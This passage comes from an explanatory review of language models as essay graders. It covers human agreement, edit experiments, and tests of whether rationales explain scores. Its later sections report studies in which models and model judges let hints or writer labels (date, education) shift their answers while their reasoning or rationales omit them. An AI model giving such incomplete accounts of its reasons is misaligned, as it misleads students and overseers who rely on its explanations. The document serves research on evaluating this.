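Here a is the correlation of scores with misspellings, b of scores with length, and c of misspellings with length. If c is 0.4, the numerator for the first rater is 0.14 − 0.74 × 0.4, or −0.156, and the partial correlation is −0.25. On that assumption, the raters and GPT-3.5 penalize misspellings about equally, although the raw correlations have opposite signs. Both raters' partial correlations would be negative for any value of c above about 0.2.

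Controlling for length doesn't solve the problem, because length may itself stand in for something else. Kundu and Barbosa think that length probably doesn't itself affect human scores and that better writers write more in the time allowed. Even a separate annotator's scores for conventions (spelling, grammar and punctuation) correlated at 0.63 with the length of these letters and at only −0.05 with misspellings. The researcher could control for more features, but nobody can list and measure everything good writers do.

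The link between length and scores also varies between sets of essays. Kucia and colleagues compared human scores with those of Llama 3.1 70B on three sets. On American school essays, length correlated more strongly with the human scores (0.71) than with the model's (0.47). On essays by school students learning English, the model's correlation was higher, at 0.33 compared with 0.18 for the human scores. On the third set, the two correlations were nearly equal.

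Kucia and colleagues take the first result as a sign that the model kept more strictly to the rubric's content criteria and didn't confuse length with quality. That is possible, but scores that follow essay quality less closely will usually follow length less closely too. GPT-3.5's correlation of 0.20 with length in the table is hardly evidence of unusual attention to content, because its scores had a correlation of only 0.23 with the first rater's.

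### Six models and their disagreements with people

Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, extended this work to six models, the newest from 2025. They used the letters about computers, 1,569 school stories about patience, and 1,917 essays by university students learning English, from a collection called DREsS. The prompt contained the essay question, the rubric, the score range and the essay, and asked for a score followed by an explanation. The QWK with human scores was:

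| | Letters | Stories | University essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 0.72 | 0.72 | not available |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

No model got above 0.34 with this prompt, and the newer models weren't consistently better. Adding two graded examples to the prompt raised Llama 3 to 0.43 on the letters, 0.46 on the stories and 0.41 on the university essays. Some of the disagreement was about severity. Llama 3's scores for the letters correlated at 0.57 with the first rater's, well above its QWK of 0.30, because QWK, unlike correlation, penalizes a consistent difference in severity.

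The models often agreed more closely with each other than with the human raters. On the letters, Llama 3 and GPT-4.1, which come from different companies, agreed with each other at a QWK of 0.73, about the same as the two human raters did. This suggests that the models share a standard that differs from the human one, and Mathew and colleagues tried to identify it.

They found that models tended to give higher scores than people did to essays that people scored low, and lower scores to essays that people scored high. They read some of the essays with the largest gaps and found that the low-scored ones were often short and underdeveloped but readable. In one, a student recommends exercise as a hobby, mainly because it improves health and helps with finding a girlfriend or boyfriend. The human rater gave it 3 out of 15, the lowest possible score, while GPT-5 mini gave it 4.5, GPT-4.1 gave it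 5.5 and Llama 2 gave it 7.5. GPT-4.1's feedback credited the student with answering the question but criticised nearly everything else.

Part of this pattern would appear with any two graders who sometimes disagree. It would appear, for example, if the letters were grouped by the first human rater's score and the second human rater's scores were used instead of the model's. The two raters' averages were 4.26 and 4.27, and their scores correlated at 0.72. A straight-line prediction then gives letters with a 2 from the first rater an average of about 2.7 from the second, and letters with a 6 an average of about 5.5. The second rater would seem to overrate weak letters and underrate strong ones even if both raters applied the same standard. Mathew and colleagues don't show this comparison between human raters, so it is unclear how much of the pattern is specific to models.

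Comparing the overall spread of scores avoids this problem. Kucia and colleagues reported that on American school essays, Llama 3.1 70B's scores had a standard deviation of 0.72 with the short prompt and 0.91 with the full rubric, compared with 1.01 for human scores. So that model did avoid the ends of the scale, though less so with the full rubric.

### Minor errors in good essays

Mathew and colleagues also concluded that models deduct more points than people do for small language errors in well-developed essays. Every essay with a top human score had at least one error that a grammar checker flagged, most often in spelling. The human rater gave 12 out of 12 to one such essay, a story about waiting patiently for a new puppy. GPT-4.1 gave it 7 and GPT-5 mini gave it 9, and both gave it 1 out of 3 for conventions.

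Some of these "errors" weren't the student's. To protect privacy, the people who prepared the ASAP essays had replaced names and other details with codes such as "@CAPS1", and in the puppy story a code replaces part of an ordinary word. GPT-5 mini gave 3 out of 12 to another story that had a top human score, and it listed the codes among the language errors and advised the student to remove them. That text is also very short and full of question marks, perhaps because someone couldn't read the handwriting, so the human rater may have scored a fuller version. A model that marks down such a text isn't necessarily stricter than a person who read the original.

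The trait scores that Kucia and colleagues collected are better evidence that models grade language strictly. Llama 3.1 70B scored the English learners' school essays on six traits from 1 to 5. With the short prompt, its average score for cohesion, or how well the ideas connect, was only 0.12 below the human average. It was 0.55 below for vocabulary, 1.04 below for grammar and 1.05 below for conventions. Five essays were enough to detect the bias on grammar. With the full rubric, the gap on cohesion grew to 0.55 points, but the gaps on grammar (0.95) and conventions (1.03) remained larger.

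The model scored grammar harshly when asked to score it separately, but that doesn't show how much grammar affected its scores for whole essays. A teacher could be strict about grammar on a separate line of a report and barely count it in the overall grade.

Mathew and colleagues suggest that people may forgive minor errors when an essay is well developed, but add that nobody can test this with today's datasets. They are right about existing scores, because essays with few errors differ from essays with many in many other ways. But a researcher could test it with new ratings, by adding the same errors to strong and weak essays and having people score the original and edited copies. If people forgive errors in good essays, the strong essays should lose fewer points than the weak ones.

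The paper also proposes adjusting models' scores for essay length or minor errors to bring them closer to human scores. This could well raise QWK, but e-rater came to overvalue long essays in the same way, by adding points for length because human scores rise with length. Before making the adjustment, a school would want to know whether raters reward length itself or something that usually comes with it.

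### Feedback that fits the score

Mathew and colleagues then checked whether the models' feedback matched the scores the models gave. They listed words associated with each rubric trait, such as "spelling" for conventions, and had a program label each mention in the feedback as praise or criticism. Low scores mostly came with criticism and high scores with praise. On the university essays, the share of essays with mostly negative comments on a trait often fell to nearly zero at the top scores. In the letters, the pattern was less regular for word choice, sentence fluency and conventions.

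This agreement is not surprising. The prompt asked for the score first, so each model was explaining a number it had already produced. A model that had picked the score at random could still have written praise to go with a 6.

To investigate which traits drove the scores, the researchers also trained a much simpler program for each model to predict its score from the number of positive and negative comments on each trait. They then used a method called SHAP to divide each prediction into contributions from the separate counts. For GPT-4.1 on the stories, praise for ideas contributed most (0.61 on average), followed by praise for organisation (0.26). For GPT-3.5, criticism of conventions contributed most (0.29). For GPT-5 mini, criticism of style (0.32) and praise for ideas (0.31) contributed about equally, while for Llama 3, praise for organisation contributed most (1.17).

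Mathew and colleagues conclude that different models rely on different traits when they grade. But their analysis shows only which comments accompany high scores, because the simpler program was given the model's comments and not the essays. If Llama 3 habitually writes "well organised" when justifying a high score, praise for organisation will predict its scores even if it gave them for vocabulary. Rare comments also can't predict much, so praise for conventions, which made up no more than 10% of any model's praise for the stories, was bound to look unimportant. Testing whether organisation affects Llama 3's scores requires changing an essay's organisation and comparing the scores before and after.

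### Changing one feature and scoring again

Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, did this with eight kinds of edit. (This is a different Wang from the one behind AutoSCORE.) They began with the rubrics of four English exams and one research collection, and found that all five reward accuracy, complex language and good organisation. They then edited essays to raise or lower one of these qualities. For an essay t and an edit e, the effect on a model's score is

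Δ(t, e) = score of the edited essay − score of the original

The effect of the edit on the model is the average over all n essays:

Δ(e) = (1/n) × Σ Δ(t, e)

One of their examples is an essay by a student who wants to open a shop selling shoes and clothes. A human rater gave it a 3 out of 5. The table shows three edits GPT-4 Turbo made to one phrase. The scores are invented.

| Version | The phrase | Model's score |
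|---|---|---|
| Original | "ive awlays had a passhine for shoes and high branded things" | 2.5 |
| Errors corrected | "I've always had a passion for shoes and high-branded items" | 3.5 |
| More complex wording | "fueled by an enduring zeal for exclusive footwear and luxury goods" | 4.0 |
| Simpler wording | "I have always loved shoes and popular brands" | 3.5 |

Correcting the errors raises this model's score from 2.5 to 3.5. The complex version also has no errors, so comparing it with the original would give the combined effect of both edits, +1.5. Comparing it with the corrected version gives the effect of complex wording alone, 4.0 − 3.5 = +0.5. If the same comparison gave +1, 0 and +0.5 for three other essays, the average effect would be (0.5 + 1 + 0 + 0.5) / 4 = +0.5. The student's plan and his reasons for it are much the same in all four versions, so a grader who scored only those should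 have given all four about the same score.

### What can spoil an edit

The main risk in editing an essay to test one feature is changing other features too. Wang and colleagues checked their edits with seven measures, including length, vocabulary and the density of errors. Correcting errors or making the wording more complex hardly changed the length of the TOEFL essays. But simplifying the essays cut the number of words by about one standard deviation, even though the researchers had instructed GPT-4 Turbo to keep the length the same. A lower score for a simplified essay could therefore be a penalty for its shorter length.

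Such measures don't detect other changes. In the essay about the shop, the student lists "shoes, clothes, and outer collectives", and GPT-4 Turbo corrected the last item to "other collectibles", though he may have meant outerwear. The complex and simple versions, as printed in the paper, also lack the original's paragraph breaks, which a grader might count under organisation. Wang and colleagues checked that the edited essays kept most of their meaning, but they used cosine similarity, which can miss changes like these.

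The changes in score also have to be measured from the right baseline. The paper says that the complex and simple versions build on the corrected one. Its error-density figures suggest that the researchers also compared both versions with the corrected one, but it doesn't say whether they did so for the scores. If they compared the scores with those of the uncorrected originals, the reported gain from complex wording includes the gain from correcting errors.

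A model may also give higher scores to text in the editor's style. GPT-4 Turbo wrote some of the edits and was one of the graders. One control is to have GPT-4 Turbo rephrase each essay at the same level of difficulty. If rephrasing alone raised scores by 0.3, only a gain beyond 0.3 could be due to complexity. A bias toward its own style can't be the whole explanation here, though, because GPT-4 Turbo's complex wording raised Llama 3 70B's scores even more than GPT-4 Turbo's own.

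Scores can also change without an edit, since many models give the same essay slightly different scores on different runs. Wang and colleagues used settings that keep this variation low. A researcher who can't do so should score the unedited essays twice to measure it. An average change of zero can also hide large effects in opposite directions, for example if complex wording raises the scores of strong essays and lowers those of weak ones, so the spread of the individual changes is worth reporting too.

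### Eight edits and four graders

Wang and colleagues tested the edits on 1,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and 2,568 from ELLIPSE, the collection of essays by school English learners that Kucia and colleagues also used. The graders included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3, which received the rubric but no scored essays. They also included three older and much smaller language models that the researchers had trained on thousands of human-scored essays. DeBERTa was the best of these three on the TOEFL essays. The graders all date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current models.

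On the TOEFL essays, with scores from 1 to 5, the average changes were:

| Edit | DeBERTa | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct all errors | +0.99 | +0.64 | +0.92 | +0.64 |
| Misspell 30% of words in half the sentences | −0.92 | −0.76 | −0.80 | −0.56 |
| Add verb agreement errors to half the sentences | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.35 | −0.24 |
| Swap 30% of words in half the sentences | −1.24 | −0.59 | −0.80 | −0.41 |
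| Use more complex wording | +0.33 | +0.27 | +0.66 | +1.19 |
| Use simpler wording | −0.27 | +0.01 | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Shuffle sentences within paragraphs | −0.06 | −0.31 | −0.24 | −0.15 |
| Shuffle sentences across the whole essay | −0.06 | −0.42 | −0.29 | −0.19 |
| **QWK with human scores, original essays** | **0.741** | **0.408** | **0.380** | **0.390** |

DeBERTa agreed with human graders far better than the other models did, so anyone choosing a grader by QWK would have picked it. Yet shuffling an essay's sentences lowered the score it gave by only 0.06 points, compared with 0.29 for GPT-4 Turbo. DeBERTa could agree with people while barely responding to sentence order because organised essays also tend to have better language. Real students almost never hand in shuffled essays, so little in its training required it to learn about order.

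One technical detail could have exaggerated the contrast. The TOEFL essays have only three human score levels, so the researchers converted DeBERTa's probabilities for low, medium and high into a score:

score = 1 × P(low) + 3 × P(medium) + 5 × P(high)

Probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 for low, medium and high give a score of 3.2. If DeBERTa is nearly certain that an essay is medium, a mild edit may hardly change the probabilities. But errors changed its scores a great deal, and on the ELLIPSE essays, where it predicted scores directly, shuffling all the sentences lowered them by only 0.07. Its weak response to sentence order therefore seems real, rather than a result of calculating scores from probabilities.

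The effects of complex wording are harder to defend. Llama 3 70B added 1.19 points for it, over a quarter of the distance from the lowest score to the highest, although the edit was meant to keep the ideas the same. The invented model that gave essay C a 4 for its vocabulary is therefore plausible. GPT-4 Turbo added 0.66 points, more than twice what it took off for shuffling a whole essay. DeBERTa, the smaller model that ignored sentence order, added half as much as GPT-4 Turbo, and on the ELLIPSE essays complex wording lowered its scores by 0.08.

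Training GPT-3.5 Turbo further on 100 human-scored essays raised its QWK from 0.408 to 0.592 on the TOEFL essays and from 0.399 to 0.629 on ELLIPSE. The gains levelled off at about 400 TOEFL essays or 200 ELLIPSE essays, with QWK close to that of BERT, another of the small models. Wang and colleagues report that the trained versions still responded to the edits, but they tested this on only a subset of the ELLIPSE essays, so the estimates are less precise. They suggest that untrained models agree less with people mostly because they grade too strictly, and that training on scored essays corrects this. This explanation fits the gap between correlation and QWK in Mathew and colleagues' results.

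### Is a change in the right direction enough?

Wang and colleagues call what they measured "rationale alignment." They conclude that GPT-4 Turbo and similar models are closer than DeBERTa to the reasoning of human experts, because these models' scores moved in the direction the rubrics imply for more kinds of edit. But the study reports no human scores for the edited essays, so it shows that the larger models respond to more of the rubric without showing whether they respond as people would.

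When the whole essay was shuffled, DeBERTa took off 0.06 points and GPT-4 Turbo took off 0.29. GPT-4 Turbo is closer to human raters if they would take off more than about 0.18 points, the midpoint between the two; otherwise DeBERTa is closer. Human raters might take off only 0.1 if they can still follow a short essay out of order. A drop of 1 point, which would make both models far too lenient, seems more likely to me because the TOEFL rubric mentions disorganisation among the serious flaws of a 1-point essay. That is a guess, but researchers could measure the actual drop.

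It is uncertain whether more complex wording should raise or lower an essay's score. In the edited essay about the shop, the student hopes to "inaugurate my own boutique" and describes it as an "emporium". The TOEFL rubric rewards varied language, but also appropriate and idiomatic word choice, so some teachers would mark this version down. If most teachers did, Llama 3's extra 1.19 points would be evidence against alignment, although a rise is the study's expected result.

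The relative sizes of the penalties come closest to showing how a model weights different features. GPT-4 Turbo took off nearly three times as much for misspelling about 15% of the words as for shuffling every sentence. That ratio depends on how severe each edit was, and misspelling only 5% of the words would presumably have lowered the score less. Without human scores for the same edits, we can't tell whether the model penalises misspelling too heavily and poor organisation too lightly.

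A proper test subtracts the human change from the model's:

gap(e) = Δ(e) for the model − Δ(e) for human raters

A gap near zero would mean that the edit affects the model's scores and the human scores equally on average. The original and the edited copy should go to different raters, since a person who has just read the original will recognise the copy, and the raters shouldn't know which essays have been edited. This wouldn't be very expensive. For the ASAP letters, the implied standard deviation of the difference between the two raters' scores is about 0.62. If differences on edited essays are similar, about 150 pairs (300 readings) for each kind of edit would be enough to estimate the human change to within 0.1 points, with 95% confidence.

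### Detecting the edit from the feedback

Wang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 Turbo's feedback changed along with the essay. They gave it a few graded examples in the prompt and had it score an original and an edited essay, then comment on each essay's organisation, language and conventions. Three graduate students in linguistics read the two sets of comments without seeing the essays. For a spelling edit, for example, each student said which set pointed out spelling errors more clearly or more often, or that they couldn't tell. The majority answer was used for each pair, and each type of edit had 25 pairs.

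| Edit | Pairs in which annotators identified the edited essay |
|---|---|
| More complex wording | 100% |
| Swapped words | 80% |
| Errors corrected | 72% |
| Misspellings | 68% |
| Verb agreement errors | 48% |
| Sentences shuffled within paragraphs | 40% |
| Simpler wording | 32% |
| Sentences shuffled across the whole essay | 20% |

The last figure is based on only five pairs out of 25, so the true rate could be between about 7% and 41%. Still, the contrast with complex wording is far too large to be due to chance. The annotators knew which kind of edit to look for, unlike a teacher reading one set of comments on one essay.

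Wang and colleagues suggest that the original essays were already weak in organisation, so GPT-4 Turbo gave plenty of advice about it whether or not the sentences had been shuffled. This seems plausible, and it means comments on organisation may be a poor guide to how organised an essay is. If a student gets almost the same comments on "abrupt transitions" before and after someone shuffles all her sentences, the comments won't help her much.

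The one pair of comments that the paper prints in full shows a different problem. After an edit added spelling errors to an essay about the importance of parks, GPT-4 Turbo also criticized the essay's structure, although the sentences were in the same order. It noted a "clear topic sentence" at the start of the original, but wrote that the misspelled copy's introduction "lacks a clear thesis statement" and that the essay ends abruptly. The misspelled text may have been harder for the model to interpret, or the errors may have lowered its assessment of everything else, like the halo effect in human raters. A single pair can't show how common this is, but a researcher could count how often comments on one trait get harsher after an edit to another.

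Feedback that mentions an edit is also only limited evidence that the rationale is faithful, because GPT-4 Turbo could mention the misspellings whether or not they had affected the score. A stricter test adds a cue that does change the score and checks whether the rationale cites it.

### Editing the argument

None of the eight edits changed the argument, the one thing the teacher in the school-hours example cared about. Wang and colleagues left out content and relevance because they could not change an essay's content without also changing its language. A new argument needs new sentences, which also add length, vocabulary and perhaps errors.

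A second edited copy can deal with much of this. Take essay C, which never answers the objection about parents' working hours. In one copy, the researcher adds two sentences that answer it. In the other, the researcher adds two sentences of the same length and difficulty that only repeat an earlier point about tired students. Both copies are longer than the original by the same amount, so the difference between them comes mostly from the argument. Suppose that over many such essays the average changes are:

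| Added sentences | Teachers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer an objection | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Repeat an earlier point | 0.0 | +0.3 |

This invented model gives the first copy 0.3 points for its added counterargument, and gives the second copy the same 0.3 points for added text that says nothing new. Someone who tested only the first copy would report that the model rewards counterarguments, though less than teachers do.

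## Testing whether the rationale explains the score

Suppose the hypothetical model that gave 0.3 points for any two added sentences explained the increase by praising the new counterargument. The praise would be valid but not faithful. Four tests can help detect this, though what they can show depends partly on whether the model writes the score or the rationale first.

### The order of score and rationale

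A language model generates each token from the text before it, so an explanation that comes after the score can't have caused the score. The explanation could still be faithful, just as a driver can accurately explain afterwards why she braked.

When a model writes its rationale before the score, the rationale becomes part of the input for the score and can influence it. But the essay is still in the input, so the model might have given the same score after any other rationale, or none.

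Training a model to write rationales can change how it scores essays, even when each rationale comes after the score and so can't affect it. In *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring*, Do, Ryu and Lee (2025) trained a small model to score each trait of an essay and then write a rationale. Its average QWK with human scores was 0.711, compared with 0.664 for the same model trained without rationales.

Many newer models are reasoning models, which developers train to write a long working text, often called thinking, before the answer. A grader that uses such a model can produce the thinking, a score and a rationale for the student. The thinking comes before the score and can influence it. The rationale often comes after the score and may leave out things that appear in the thinking.

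The effect of more reasoning on agreement with human scores varies by grader. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), GPT-5.4's kappa rose from 0.701 with no reasoning to 0.760 with a little, then hardly changed. Kappa for the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano fell from 0.750 to 0.700 with a little reasoning and recovered to about 0.74 with more. Kappa for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview stayed between 0.788 and 0.794 throughout. A steady kappa doesn't prove that reasoning had no effect, because some scores may have moved towards the human ones while others moved away.

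### Reversing the order

In the first test, the model scores the same essays under two prompts that differ only in whether the score or the rationale comes first. The researcher runs each prompt several times because some scores vary between runs of the same prompt. If the scores differ more between the two prompts than between runs of the same prompt, writing the rationale first probably affects the score.

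A change in score may not come from the rationale's content, though, because any text before the score could have the same effect. A third prompt should therefore ask for something neutral first, such as a summary of the essay. If the order of rationale and score makes no difference, the model may have ignored the rationale, or the rationale may have led to the score it would have given anyway.

*LLM as a Scorer* (Chen, Chu and Nakayama, 2024) tested whether scores changed when four GPT models, all now old, gave their reasons before or after the score. The models rated 25 sets of dialogues written by language models from 1 (no problems) to 10 (severe problems). With one prompt format, a version of GPT-4 averaged 5.34 when it gave its reasons first and 3.26 when it gave the score first. The reasons were similar in both orders, so they poorly explain why the score wasn't higher or lower. A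 later version of GPT-4 averaged 7.54 and 7.69, so the effect doesn't occur in every model.

The prompt also told the models to weigh the number of problems more heavily than their impact. A model that has just listed the problems can base its rating on the list, which may explain the higher ratings. When Chen and colleagues removed this and other special rules, the order had less effect.

Studies disagree on whether models score essays better when they write the rationale before the score. *Exploring LLM Prompting Strategies for Joint Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation* (2024) found that prompted models scored better if they wrote feedback first. In contrast, when Do and colleagues trained their model to write the rationale first, its average QWK fell from 0.711 to 0.682, and it did worse on all 11 traits. But they trained a small model on rationales that Llama 3.1 70B wrote after seeing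 the human scores, which is very different from prompting a large model. Neither result shows which order makes the rationale more faithful. If a school puts the score first to raise QWK, the rationale cannot have influenced that score.

### Predicting the score from the rationale alone

For the second test, the researcher removes any direct mention of the score from the rationale, such as "this earns a 4", then asks a person or program that hasn't seen the essay to predict the score from what remains. If the predictions are accurate, the rationale contains information about the score and isn't just generic praise that would suit any essay.

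Chu and colleagues, who used rationales to help small models score essays, ran a version of this test. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B write rationales for each essay's traits, then trained five small models to predict the human trait scores from the rationales alone. They report that on nearly all traits, most of the models kept over 80% of the QWK they reached with the essays alone. For T5, which averaged 0.695 with the essays, 80% would be about 0.56.

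Chu and colleagues describe this as a test of faithfulness. But the rationales can't have caused the scores that the small models were predicting, because people had scored the essays years before GPT-3.5 existed. The rationales predicted the scores because both depended on the essays. A strong essay tends to get a high score from a rater and a complimentary rationale from a language model.

The result would be just as ambiguous if the target were the score from the model that wrote the rationale. Praise can accompany high scores without having caused them, as with the comments Mathew and colleagues analysed.

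A poor result may be due to the small model rather than the rationales. One of the five small models, Pegasus, kept only about 40% of its essay-only performance with GPT-3.5's rationales and 50% with Llama's. It had the same rationales as the other four, so the problem was probably Pegasus. A researcher who had tried only Pegasus might have concluded that the rationales contained little information.

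Chu and colleagues also gave the small models the essay and the rationale together. Adding GPT-3.5's rationales raised T5's average QWK only from 0.695 to 0.708, so the rationales seem to have provided little information that T5 couldn't already get from the essay.

### Altering the rationale

The third test works only when the model writes its rationale before the score. The researcher edits the rationale and has the model continue from the edited version to a score. With essay C, for example, "does not address counterarguments" could become "answers the main counterargument". If the score rises from 4 to 5, but stays at 4 when the model continues from the unedited rationale, the edit caused the rise.

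A higher score after the edit would show that the score depends on the rationale. But the edit is false, so a model that raises its score is also grading badly by relying on a claim that the essay contradicts. If the score stays at 4, the model may have ignored the rationale, or it may have checked the claim against the essay and rejected it. Edits that keep the rationale true are therefore worth trying, such as replacing it with an equally accurate one that says more about the essay's weaknesses.

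A cruder test replaces the whole rationale with three dots. If the score changes, the rationale affected it, but it may still leave out other factors.

This approach comes from research on reasoning in general. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut Claude models' reasoning short, added mistakes to it and paraphrased it. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others, so results from mathematics questions may not hold for essays. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, inserts altered reasoning and checks whether the output changes. It also requires the answer to be consistent with the reasoning.

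A related test is to edit the student's work instead. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) has language models score transcripts of teaching with a rubric and rank the sentences in them. It then uses deletion tests to compare these rankings with ones from SHAP, the method that Mathew and colleagues used on models' comments. A researcher could adapt this to essays by making two copies of an essay, then deleting the rationale's cited passages from the first and other passages of the same length from the second. If the first copy's score doesn't fall further than the second's, the rationale probably didn't cite the passages that mattered most.

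### Planting an irrelevant cue

The fourth test adds something that shouldn't affect the score, then checks whether the score moves and whether the rationale mentions it. In an invented example, a model scores 100 essays twice, once as written and once with a header saying that the student is in an honours class. The header changes 30 of the scores, and 3 of the 30 rationales that accompany the changed scores mention the honours class. The acknowledgement rate is

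3 / 30 = 10%

With only 30 changed scores, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 27%. Some of the scores might also have changed without the header. If scoring the plain essays twice changes 5 scores out of 100, only about 25 of the 30 changes are due to the header, and the rate is closer to 12%.

The rate should include only the changed scores. If 27 of the 70 rationales for unchanged scores also mentioned the honours class, the rate over all 100 would be 30%, which would greatly overstate how often the model's rationales disclosed the header's influence.

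If the header has no effect on the scores, the model has passed a test of fairness for this cue. But the result doesn't show whether its rationales are faithful, because there was no influence to report. If the scores change and the rationales mention the header, the model can report this influence. It may still fail to report the influence of vocabulary, which is less noticeable than a header at the top of the page.

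Young traces the method to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They biased models towards particular answers, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or arranging the example questions so that their answers followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their step-by-step reasoning didn't mention the cue.

Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the test to two reasoning models that newer ones have since replaced. According to Young, the researchers added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so greater length is not a sign that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

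Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. These rates depend on how acknowledgements are classified. When Young used three methods to classify the same 10,276 cases, the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Mentions of hints were also far more common in the models' thinking (about 87.5%) than in their answers (28.6%).

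*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examines 10,506 cases where a model followed a misleading hint. In 11.8% of them, neither the model's thinking nor its answer mentioned the hint. Someone reading only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of the cases. For a school, this suggests keeping the thinking when the model's provider makes it available, because a student who reads only the final rationale may miss an influence that the thinking describes.

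### Model judges that don't mention the cue

Unlike multiple-choice questions, essays have no right answers, so tests on model judges are closer to grading. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash by having them choose the better of two texts and give a short reason. The test used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Labels attributed the texts to an expert, a human, a language model or an unknown source, or dated them to 1950 or 2025. The researchers then swapped the labels and left the texts unchanged.

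GPT-4o chose the first factual answer 72 times out of 100 when it was labeled 2025 and the other 1950, but only 42 times when the labels were swapped, so at least 30 verdicts must have changed. Some of the other shifts were only 3 to 7 points, which could be chance with 100 pairs. None of the about 3,400 rationales across all conditions mentioned a label as a reason. They gave reasons such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

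An expert's name or a recent date is arguably some evidence that a factual answer is correct, so a judge may be right to use such labels. But if it does, it should mention them in its explanation. The prompt may have discouraged this by asking for the verdict first, then a brief explanation, and by telling the judge to consider correctness and clarity. The judge might have acknowledged the labels in some cases if the explanation had come first or could have been longer.

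A follow-up by an overlapping team did find some. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six judges, all now old, and added labels for the writer's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Some of their results were:

| Judge | Texts | Labels swapped | Shift in choices (points) | Rationales that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Factual answers | 2025 and 1950 | 30 | 0% |
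| Gemma 3 27B | Factual answers | 2025 and 1950 | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3 235B | Factual answers | 2025 and 1950 | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3 235B | Stories | 2025 and 1950 | 29 | 5% |
| Qwen3 235B | Stories | Educated and uneducated | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | 2025 and 1950 | 71 | 0% |

Qwen often mentioned the date when judging factual answers and rarely when judging stories, although the date shifted its choices about as much in both cases. Across all judges and labels, the average acknowledgement rate was 10% for factual answers and 2% for stories. Essays leave as much room for interpretation as stories do, so essay graders may also rarely acknowledge the labels that influence them. The education label also resembles information a real grader might see, such as the name of a school or class.

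These percentages cover all the rationales, including those for verdicts that didn't change, so they aren't quite comparable with the 10% in the invented example. Mentioning a label also doesn't show that the label affected the verdict. With factual answers, 46% of Qwen's rationales mentioned the writer's ethnicity, but its choices shifted by only 3 points.

Neither study used student essays, but the design would be easy to adapt. A researcher could put the honours header on a random half of the essays, have the model score them all with rationales, then move the header to the other half and repeat. The edits from Wang and colleagues' study would work too. If more complex wording raises an essay's score by a point, the rationale should mention the wording.

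### Does leaving out a cue make a rationale unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that these tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A score has many causes, and a short rationale has to omit some of them. If the honours header raised essay C from a 4 to a 5, a rationale about the essay's position and examples might correctly report the reasons for most of the score and leave out only the header's effect.

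That is a fair objection to calling the whole rationale false, but a student who got a 4 without the header would want to know what caused the difference in scores.

Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result, using small models and hints such as a professor's suggested answer. When a model changed its answer after seeing a hint, its explanation didn't mention the hint at least 80% of the time. They then had the models answer each question many times and calculated the probability that at least one explanation would mention the hint. With the professor's hint and 16 attempts, the probability was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. With less personal hints, it hardly rose as the number of attempts increased.

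The 90% is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because it allows 16 attempts, while a student gets only one rationale. A model that randomly mentioned the hint in one attempt out of ten would have an 81% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁶). The researchers argue that random mentions should increase similarly for every type of hint, but a hint that the models almost never mention would stay near zero even with 16 attempts.

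Their second argument is stronger. It separates the effect a cue has through the explanation from the effect it has directly. For essays, the researcher would save one rationale written without the header and one written with it, then combine each with each version of the essay. The invented average scores are:

| | Essay without the header | Essay with the header |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale written without it | 4.0 | 4.1 |
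| Rationale written with it | 4.4 | 4.5 |

Changing only the header raises the score from 4.0 to 4.1, a direct effect of 0.1. Changing only the rationale raises it from 4.0 to 4.4, an indirect effect of 0.4. Most of this header's influence therefore passes through the rationale, even if the rationale never mentions the honours class. The header might lead the model to describe the argument more generously, which then raises the score.

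Zaman and Srivastava measured the probability of the hinted answer instead of an essay score. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even when the explanation didn't mention the hint. So an explanation can influence the answer without revealing everything that influenced the explanation. Someone checking a grader for favouritism needs to know about the header, which a rationale that only sounds a little more generous won't reveal.

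### Are unfaithful rationales still useful?

A rationale that had no effect on the score can still be good feedback, like the advice to answer the objection about working parents. A method from Do and colleagues relies on this. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the essay and the human scores, and asked it to explain the scores. Llama couldn't report the raters' reasons, because it had only their scores. Yet a GPT-4-based evaluation of 100 samples rated these rationales more accurate, complete and specific than those Llama wrote without knowing the scores. These judgements came from a model and not from students, but a model may well explain a sound score better than one it has to choose itself. The school shouldn't present such a rationale as the rater's reason for the score.

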